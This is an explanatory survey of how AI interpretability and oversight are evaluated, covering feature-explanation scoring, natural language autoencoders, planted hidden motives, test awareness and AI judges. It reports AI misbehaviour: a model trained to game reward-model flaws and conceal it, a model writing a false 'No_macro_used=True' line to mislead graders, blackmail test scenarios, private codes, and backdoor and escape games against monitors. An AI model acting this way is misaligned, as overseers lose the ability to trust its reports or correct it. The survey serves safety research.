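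The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons were active. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. So the explanations contained real information, but a user who relied on them would often be wrong. Among these 300, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1), which is less surprising given that all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

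A wrong explanation can get a perfect simulation score because of how the test text is chosen. Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about 2001, but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test text. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is only about 0.5%.

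In their other test, Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons play the causal role their explanations suggest. They looked for tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly and that depend on the concept in the explanation, such as completing "The year after 2000 is". They then ran the model on one prompt while setting the neuron to the value it had taken on a different prompt. If the neuron carries the information about years, swapping its value should change the answer accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the suggested role.

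This doesn't contradict the finding that simulation scores were a reasonable substitute for ablation scores, because the tests measure different things. Ablation scoring measures whether predicted activations have nearly the same effect on the output as real ones, however small that effect is. It doesn't test whether the model relies on the neuron to process information about years. Huang and colleagues suspect that the important information is spread over many neurons, and some of their results fit this. A simple classifier that read 16 neurons with similar explanations identified phrases that fitted the concept with an F1 score of 0.73, while one that read 16 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer scored 0.69. Part of the problem may therefore be explaining neurons one at a time, which better-written explanations from GPT-4 wouldn't fix.

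### Text that leaves a feature silent

Researchers have since moved from explaining neurons to explaining *features*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Each item is a feature, and features often have simpler meanings than neurons do. A single autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to explain by hand.

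Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a free pipeline for this. Simulation requires a prediction for every token, so they introduced scoring methods that require less of the scoring model. In *detection*, the scorer reads an explanation and a set of short passages and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the scorer reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. Both methods check the scorer's answers against the measured activations.

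Many of the passages should not activate the feature. If they all did, the explanation "any English text" would be right every time. A typical feature in the work of Paulo and colleagues activates on less than 0.01% of the text, so most of what an explanation has to capture is when the feature doesn't activate. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad, but a simulator that used it would still score well. A passage about a bus stop would expose the mistake, but most randomly chosen passages wouldn't, because few of them contain the word.

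Random text can also fail to test an explanation properly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to two unrelated things, Socrates and Los Angeles, which together account for about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither, and so of providing no real test of any explanation of the feature. Choosing passages that strongly excite the feature solves only part of the problem. If those passages all mention Socrates, an explainer that leaves out Los Angeles loses no points. An explainer with something to hide could exploit this by describing a feature's ordinary behaviour accurately and omitting a rare trigger.

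Detection is also more forgiving than simulation, because the scorer can pick the right passage without identifying which word matters. Fuzzing, by contrast, can give a high score to an explanation that names the right words but omits their context. Paulo and colleagues suggest using both detection and fuzzing, since a large gap between the two scores indicates which mistake an explanation makes.

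Their pipeline also tests explanations by intervening on the model. The researchers switch a feature on while the model writes, give the text to a scoring model, and measure how much more probability it assigns to the explanation than it does for text written normally. One feature made the model write words related to reputation, although no simple description covered the inputs that activated it. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing would get about 0.5, so the input-based score had largely missed the effect that the intervention showed. They compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can force the model to repeat a single word, which makes the effect easy to explain.

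### How much the scores vary

An explanation's score should stay roughly the same if someone repeats the test on equally suitable text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 250 features at a time from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the explanation and the wording of the explanation. For each change they calculated an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that the same features keep getting high scores, while a value near 0 means that the score reflects almost nothing lasting about the feature. The figures for Pythia are as follows.

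| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The random draw of texts alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia. Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoder designs, but the design accounted for less than 7%. On Apertus, the design mattered most for detection scores, where it explained 11% of the variation and the choice of texts explained 50%. The average score over all the features changed much less between draws, but the ten best-explained features from one draw would be almost entirely different from the ten from a second.

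Some of this may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to programming code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of ordinary web text, and the random draws all came from the same collection, so specialised features can't be the whole explanation.

Changing the explainer affected the scores less than changing the examples did, except in fuzzing. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the experiment shows how much the scores depend on the explainer but not how much they depend on the scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues claim only that the scores are unreliable, and even a perfectly repeatable score could measure the wrong thing.

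### High scores without reading the explanation

Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a scorer could do if it ignored the explanation. He examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 features in GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about features. The passages that activated a feature were 17 tokens long, and the software had usually cut them so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. In the other passages, the marks almost never fell there.

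A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked therefore gets nearly everything right. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage, was 0.979, while guessing would give 0.5. The language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838. Neuronpedia hadn't kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, and he wasn't certain which version had produced them. If the software had placed the marks in the non-activating passages completely at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the models. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and that result doesn't depend on where the marks were.

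OpenAI's original data contain a different shortcut. For each neuron, the files list the five excerpts that activate it most, followed by the random ones. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none afterwards had an average simulation score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this shortcut, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. Still, the comparison shows that a simulator can outscore GPT-4 just by telling the most activating excerpts from the random ones, even if its predictions within each excerpt are useless.

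There is little evidence that the language models on Neuronpedia used the middle-token shortcut. The shortcut gave the wrong answer on only 16 items per model, and the models rarely gave that answer. Chen also didn't show that shortcuts had put features in the wrong order. He rescored 49 features on text cut at random places, using a commercial scoring model called Jev. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the old and new rankings were fairly similar (correlation 0.73). The new passages were also longer and differently mixed, so the fall isn't all due to the shortcut.

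On the new passages, he also gave the models explanations of other features. Jev's average score dropped from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of a small open model from Meta, with 8 billion parameters, dropped from 0.194 to 0.019. This is good evidence that both models were using the explanations and that the explanations contained something useful. The original score of 0.838 couldn't have shown either on its own.

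Shortcuts become more dangerous when developers train a model on the scores. Chen trained a small scorer on the Neuronpedia passages, and it reached 0.526 on features it hadn't seen. An identical scorer given no explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of that result. Developers who train models to translate activations into words therefore need to find such shortcuts before training reinforces them.

### From features to behaviour

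Predicting when a feature is active is only a small step towards predicting what a model will do. Knowing that a feature responds to "stop" after "don't", for example, tells a user very little about how the model will answer a request for medical advice. *ALMANACS*, a test published in 2023, examines whether explanations help predict behaviour. One model tries to predict a second model's answers to new questions, with and without explanations of the second model's earlier behaviour. The explanations didn't consistently improve the predictions. Chen's comparison with other features' explanations gives a more encouraging result, but for the easier task of predicting when a feature is active.

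### What is measured and what is only agreed

The measured activations are the main independent check in all of these experiments. Software records them from the target model and a formula compares them with the predictions, so this step doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Interventions are also an independent check, because the target model's output either changes as predicted or doesn't. Comparing an explanation with those of other features doesn't require trusting the scorer either. The same scorer is given the same passages both times, so a large and consistent gap in scores must come from the explanations.

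Recording activations still takes care. When Chen recomputed some of Neuronpedia's activations without the special marker that tells GPT-2 where a text begins, his values had a typical correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones, compared with 0.98 when he included it. Anyone who left out the marker would be testing explanations against the wrong numbers, and having more models check the results wouldn't help if they all received the same file.

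Similarity between explanations, by contrast, measures only agreement. As well as running simulations, Lee and colleagues graded GPT-3.5's explanations by how closely they resembled GPT-4's. They recognised that GPT-4's explanations were not ground truth, and mostly limited the comparison to neurons with high simulation scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations could remain very similar while their scores changed a great deal. Nearly identical descriptions of a feature from two models are therefore weak evidence that either description is right.

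Until a person tests it, the meaning of an explanation's words also rests on agreement between the models. A high simulation score shows that the simulator could use the explanation, but a human reader may understand it differently. To test this, she could take the simulator's place, predict from the explanation where the feature will be active, and compare her predictions with the measurements. Doing this thoroughly is expensive. For image networks, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that having three people label 50,000 images for a single neuron and explanation would cost roughly $600, and that doing so for a few thousand neurons would cost up to $1 million. But a random sample of features, with a few dozen passages each, would be enough to show whether people and the simulator generally understand the explanations in the same way.

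## Models trained to translate another model's internal states, and tests with planted motives

To explain GPT-2 XL's neurons, GPT-4 read text excerpts with activation numbers beside the words. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method in which one model takes in a whole activation, the full list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token, and writes a short description of it. A second model then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls the pair a *natural language autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a more restricted form, here a few paragraphs of English. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently developed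 a closely related method.

### From numbers to English and back

The method starts with three copies of one language model. The target model stays as it is and supplies the activations. The *verbalizer* receives an activation at the point where a word would normally enter the network, along with instructions to describe it. The *reconstructor*, a copy without the later layers, reads the description and produces a list of numbers. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to reduce this error:

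error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. To compute the error, software subtracts one list from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. Researchers usually report the *variance explained*, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (error ÷ error from guessing the average)

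For example, suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8), its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), and the average activation is (0.4, 0.2). The reconstruction's squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the squared error from guessing the average is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. The variance explained is therefore 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the published figures average over many activations.

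A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a *warm start*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained was typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

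In the main stage of training, which needs no summaries, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to small errors. For three Claude models, this stage raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. The blog post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a similar figure, 0.712, from an outside test of the autoencoders Anthropic released publicly.

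The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Anthropic relies on the warm start to keep the descriptions readable, along with a penalty for drifting from the style the warm start taught. Because the warm start draws on Opus 4.5's guesses about how a model thinks, trusting the descriptions partly means trusting those guesses.

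### What a good reconstruction proves

As in the neuron experiments, the original activation is a measurement that the explaining models can't alter, so if the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried information about the activation. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor only needs a text that identifies the activation, and such a text can still describe it wrongly. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

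The reconstructor also has an advantage over human readers, because it started as a copy of the target model and trained alongside the verbalizer. If the verbalizer regularly writes "wolves" when the target model is reading about greyhounds, the reconstructor can learn to produce the greyhound activation from "wolves". The reconstruction error will fall, but the description will mislead human readers.

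*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, compared two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries for the first in the usual way, but for the second it was told to make every statement false. In a summary of a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Once both autoencoders were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims in each one's descriptions fitted the text.

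| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although nearly everything it wrote was wrong. One possible reason is that a few correct details are enough to rebuild much of an activation. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. Another is that the errors were consistent, such as "wolves" for greyhounds.

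Another experiment in the post is more encouraging. The researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the main stage of training removed it completely within the first 12% of the run. The sentence took up space without helping the reconstructor, because it was the same for every activation. This suggests that training removes statements that carry no information, though it can still keep false statements that carry some.

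These results come from one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. According to the post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme are plausible, as are 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% about details. Yet it explains less of the variance (0.61) than the small model's autoencoder does, so variance explained is a poor guide to which autoencoder writes more accurate descriptions.

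Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separated the two abilities by using a reconstructor as the judge. For 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the description of an activation with descriptions of other activations, and the correct description led to a closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. The next test compared the original description with copies in which one claim had been replaced with a false one. The original led to a closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time in a sample of 35, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is not clearly better than chance.

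That second test had to assume that the unaltered description was true. Many claims in such descriptions are false, so some of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another, leaving the judge nothing to detect. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found something similar without making that assumption. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a related test, run as a control, detected only 28% of the time a topic known to be present. Reconstructions held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that they depend on the gist of a description and very little on its details.

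### Looking for private codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code, so that a description reads as ordinary English while the useful information lies in its word choice or the order of its points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting descriptions while preserving their meaning: they shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences caused a larger drop, but that also removes information. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite descriptions and also found that very little was lost.

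These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but they can miss one that gives words false meanings. If "wolves" has come to stand for greyhounds, the French translation "loups" may still stand for greyhounds.

Dingeto found codes based on false claims in a small artificial setting, where software filled in story templates so that the true content of every activation was known in advance. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had trained without seeing the pair's output, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Nobody has shown that autoencoders for large models develop such codes, but a paraphrase test alone can't rule them out.

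### Confabulated explanations

People can check some claims in a description against the text the target model was reading. One description of Opus 4.6's activations during a couplet about a carrot contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. AI researchers call such inventions *confabulations*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the claims the verbalizers made about the text and judge whether each was true. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

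They then tried using the reconstructor to tell true claims from false ones. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstructor's error more than deleting a false one. But the difference was so noisy in individual descriptions that it gave only weak evidence about whether a single claim was true.

Outside researchers have found worse results on smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models using Anthropic's method. As the reconstructions improved, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose. In the Alignment Forum experiment, plausible claims likewise fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstructions improved. Lek and colleagues also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that 76% to 93% of claims were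 unsupported by the text or contradicted it. These studies used different target models and different AI judges from Anthropic's, so they don't show that its finding about Claude is wrong.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation. If a model is about to write "rabbit" at the end of a line, a description that mentions a rabbit may be accurate even though the word hasn't appeared. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, but nobody knows by how much.

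The descriptions also contain a lot of useful information. When Lek and colleagues gave another model a description and ten possible continuations of the original text, it picked the right one at least 96% of the time. A reader can therefore treat descriptions as hints, and Anthropic similarly recommends reading them for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

Part of the problem may be how the reward works. Suppose that activations point north, south, east or west equally often, and that a description correctly narrows one down to "north or south". This information is useful, but it doesn't help a reconstructor that has to name a single direction. If it guesses north, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Its average error would also be 2 with no description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling out east and west.

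Lek and colleagues propose an alternative called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy narrows the answer to north or east, a description that says "north or south" is enough to identify it as north. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. But the reward still doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may continue to reward unsupported wording.

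Even an accurate description of the text may reveal nothing about the model that a reader couldn't have learned from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions from earlier methods of this kind added nothing to what the describing model could get from the target's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model given the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to track progress in training. To show that an autoencoder reads the model's state, researchers need to test it on information that isn't in the text.

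### Edits that changed a rhyme

Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal its plan for a line it hasn't written yet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 typically writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". The descriptions at the line break already mention a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description there, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference between them to the target model's activation at that point.

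When they added enough of it, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

Like other interventions on a target model, this is an independent check, but it tests the reconstructor more directly than it tests the original description. Steering the model strongly towards mice might make it produce "mouse" even if it had not planned a rhyme.

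Their other experiment avoids some of this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't name the answer it produced, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. But the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

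Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld think that conclusion goes too far. The edited state clearly affects the choice of number, but it could represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief, and the same edit would work in either case.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

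Developers test models in invented scenarios and want to know whether the models notice that the scenarios are invented. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never suggested in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

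Nobody can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect that belief and looked at whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model grade the description of each token. A transcript counted as aware if the grader found awareness of a test in any of its descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time.

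They made three comparisons:

1. They compared transcripts from tests with transcripts from real use. On real programming sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. On tests, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 cases. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.
2. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from the pattern associated with being tested. The measured awareness rose or fell accordingly.
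3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The rule about 50 descriptions makes the measurement sensitive to rare mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness in less than 1% of real conversations with Claude, which suggests that the grader makes few such mistakes on them. The figure was 26% for problems in a well-known programming test and 16% for cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding. But test prompts often look like exam questions, so the grader could make more mistakes on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the hardest part of designing the grader was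 separating descriptions that mention a test from those that only describe a test-like format.

The method can also fail to detect awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Describing every token would take a lot of compute, since the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers therefore advise using the percentages only to compare conditions.

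Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but not that it is a belief about being tested. A state that responded to artificial-sounding prompts would react to all three manipulations in the same way. This is a good objection to the word "awareness", but it is less reassuring to a developer, because a model that reacts to artificial prompts could behave differently in tests whether or not it believes it is being tested. To find out whether that happens, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the model's behavior changes.

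### Planted motives as ground truth

A *planted motive* is a hidden aim that researchers deliberately train into a test model. Because the researchers know what it is, they can score investigators on finding it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues built a well-known example in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a later version, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden aim is to get high scores from the *reward model*, the program that grades a model's responses during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws supposedly common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and others were not, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. An investigator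 who notices odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes, must still discover the aim behind it to succeed.

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four human teams, and three found the motive, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of test models with hidden behaviours. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the job to AI agents that question the target model and inspect its activations. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data. That would be much less useful for finding a real hidden motive, which might not come from any particular document.

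Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their natural language autoencoder on general text, without the invented documents, and gave it to a new agent. According to Anthropic, agents that had the autoencoder but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting activations. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

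The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the early-stage data, which contained the invented documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

Both modules of the autoencoder started as copies of the model under investigation, which is how the motive could appear in the descriptions although it was absent from the autoencoder's training text. The investigators were therefore relying on a copy of a model trained to conceal its aim. The copy revealed the aim anyway, perhaps because the reward for a good reconstruction favours including whatever the activation contains. A test on one model can't establish that this would always happen.

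The choice of layer also helped. The team trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same test model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Most of the team's other experiments used a layer two-thirds of the way through. Explanations from autoencoders trained there often mentioned individual flaws but not reward models. Investigators of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and would have to try several.

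### Who graded the investigators

These win rates depend on a chain of checkers, most of which are models made by Anthropic.

| Task | Who did it | What could expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Describing activations | Verbalizer, trained from a copy of the target | Measured activations, though they are a weak test of single claims |
| Investigating the target | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6's grade |
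| Grading the reports | Claude Opus 4.6 | Human grades on 22 reports |
| Grading 22 reports by hand | Two of the researchers | The planted motive |

The chain reaches ground truth in the last row, where people who knew what the researchers had planted compared the reports with it, without needing any model's opinion. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the paper by Marks and colleagues and so couldn't recall the answer.

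The evidence that Opus 4.6 graded reports correctly beyond those 22 is weaker. The researchers adjusted the grading instructions until Opus 4.6 agreed with them on the 22 reports, then used the final version on every run. Agreement on those reports doesn't show how often the grader is right on new ones. Even if Opus 4.6 had matched the human grades on 22 new reports, its error rate could still plausibly have been as high as 13%, about the same as the win rate.

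The comparison between agents with and without the autoencoder is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the same grader marked both groups. It could still be biased if the grader was more generous to one kind of report. The researchers had told the grader to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought an earlier grader had given too little. This change may well have been fair, but it favours agents with tools that supply such evidence. It would take little effort to settle the matter by having people grade a random sample of new reports without knowing which tools the agent had used.

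### Models that answer questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in or whether the target model thinks it is being tested. Researchers train it on examples where they already know the answer, usually because they put the relevant information in the target model's instructions. Unlike a verbalizer's training, this training is tied directly to ground truth. But researchers can only write such examples for things they know how to set up in advance.

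Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizer into an oracle by training it on questions and answers. It did better than an oracle trained directly from Opus 4.6, but a simpler method, which first trains the model to reproduce the words that came before the activation, was often about as good and cost less. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. The oracles also confidently invented answers, and these are harder to recognise than a verbalizer's inventions because the question suggests a plausible answer. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" may only be a guess prompted by the question. A verbalizer mentioning Russian without being asked is stronger evidence.

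### From planted motives to unplanned ones

Developers want to find motives that nobody planted. Success on the Haiku 3.5 variant is only weak evidence that they could, partly because the model was trained on documents that named reward-model bias and described it at length, so the verbalizer had words for it. A motive that developed gradually because certain behaviour scored well in training might never have been described in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that models may be unable to put some of the information in activations into words. For instance, a model with a secret trigger may be unable to state the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

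Planted motives can also be too easy to find. *AuditBench* notes that models that confess freely are poor substitutes for models that conceal their aims, and its test models vary in how strongly they resist confessing. This makes the tests harder, but researchers still choose the motives and the training that hides them, and a scheming model might hide its aim in a way they didn't anticipate.

Investigators in these tests also know there is something to find. In a real audit there may be nothing, so it also matters how often an agent would accuse a harmless model, and the win rates don't measure that. An audit that finds nothing isn't very reassuring either. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an agent would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the agent finds nothing, the probability only falls to 8.6%. Ten independent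 audits would bring it down to about 2%, but repeated audits with the same tool at the same layer are not independent and will probably miss the same things.

Dingeto suggests changing the target model to make it easier to read. The method, RECAP, adds small predictors during training that reward the model for keeping chosen information in a form that a simple program can read from its activations. Dingeto tested it on Pythia-160M, a very small model, by having an adversary rewrite descriptions to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The adversary removed about 87% of the reconstruction penalty that a lie would normally incur, so the score was almost useless as a lie detector. A separate program that read the activations could still distinguish the lies very well if the model had been trained with RECAP, but no better than chance if it hadn't. However, somebody has to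 choose the information in advance, which is hard for a motive nobody has anticipated.

Some evidence comes from faults that nobody planted. While checking Claude Mythos Preview before its release, Anthropic found that the model had used a macro (a shortcut in code) after the instructions forbade it, and had added a line to the program that read "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations contained reasoning about how to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone can see from the program that the line is false, but the evidence about why the model added it comes from the verbalizer.

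Anthropic could confirm more in the case of an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one conversation before the user had given any plausible hint of being Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they searched the training data and found such examples. The verbalizer had only provided a clue, and the researchers didn't have to trust it once they had found the faulty examples. But they knew to look because the model was visibly answering in the wrong language, and a model that hides its motive may give them no such reason.

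## Experiments on AI judges: capability gaps, persuasive accounts and shared errors

An AI judge reads work and decides whether to accept it, usually without seeing the activations of the model that produced it. Developers would often like to judge a newer, stronger model's work with an older, weaker model that they have some reason to trust. How useful the verdicts are then depends on how much stronger the newer model is. Researchers can measure this effect on tasks where they know the right answer and keep it from the judge.

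### Four games between unequal models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had up to 14 language models play four games in which a target tries to get past a checker. Every model played both roles.

- In Mafia, a party game, one player is secretly a killer and removes another player each night. The five villagers are the checkers, and each day the surviving players vote on whom to expel.
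- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, the target alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input. The checker has to notice that something is hidden there.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates what happens and decides whether the escape succeeded.

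The results use Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns a difference in rating into odds:

probability that the checker wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((target's rating − checker's rating) ÷ 400))

If the target's rating is 400 points higher, the checker wins about 9% of games. Each model had separate ratings for its two roles in each game, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A gap of 400 in general ratings means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times as often as the weaker model's. That gap doesn't determine the odds in a particular game, because general ability may help one role more than the other. In Debate, for example, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the target more, but only because stronger models produced more backdoors that worked,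 not because those backdoors were harder to spot.

### Turning each approved model into the next checker

A developer could bridge a large capability gap in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, once approved, checks a stronger one still, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Making the steps smaller makes each one easier but increases the number needed.

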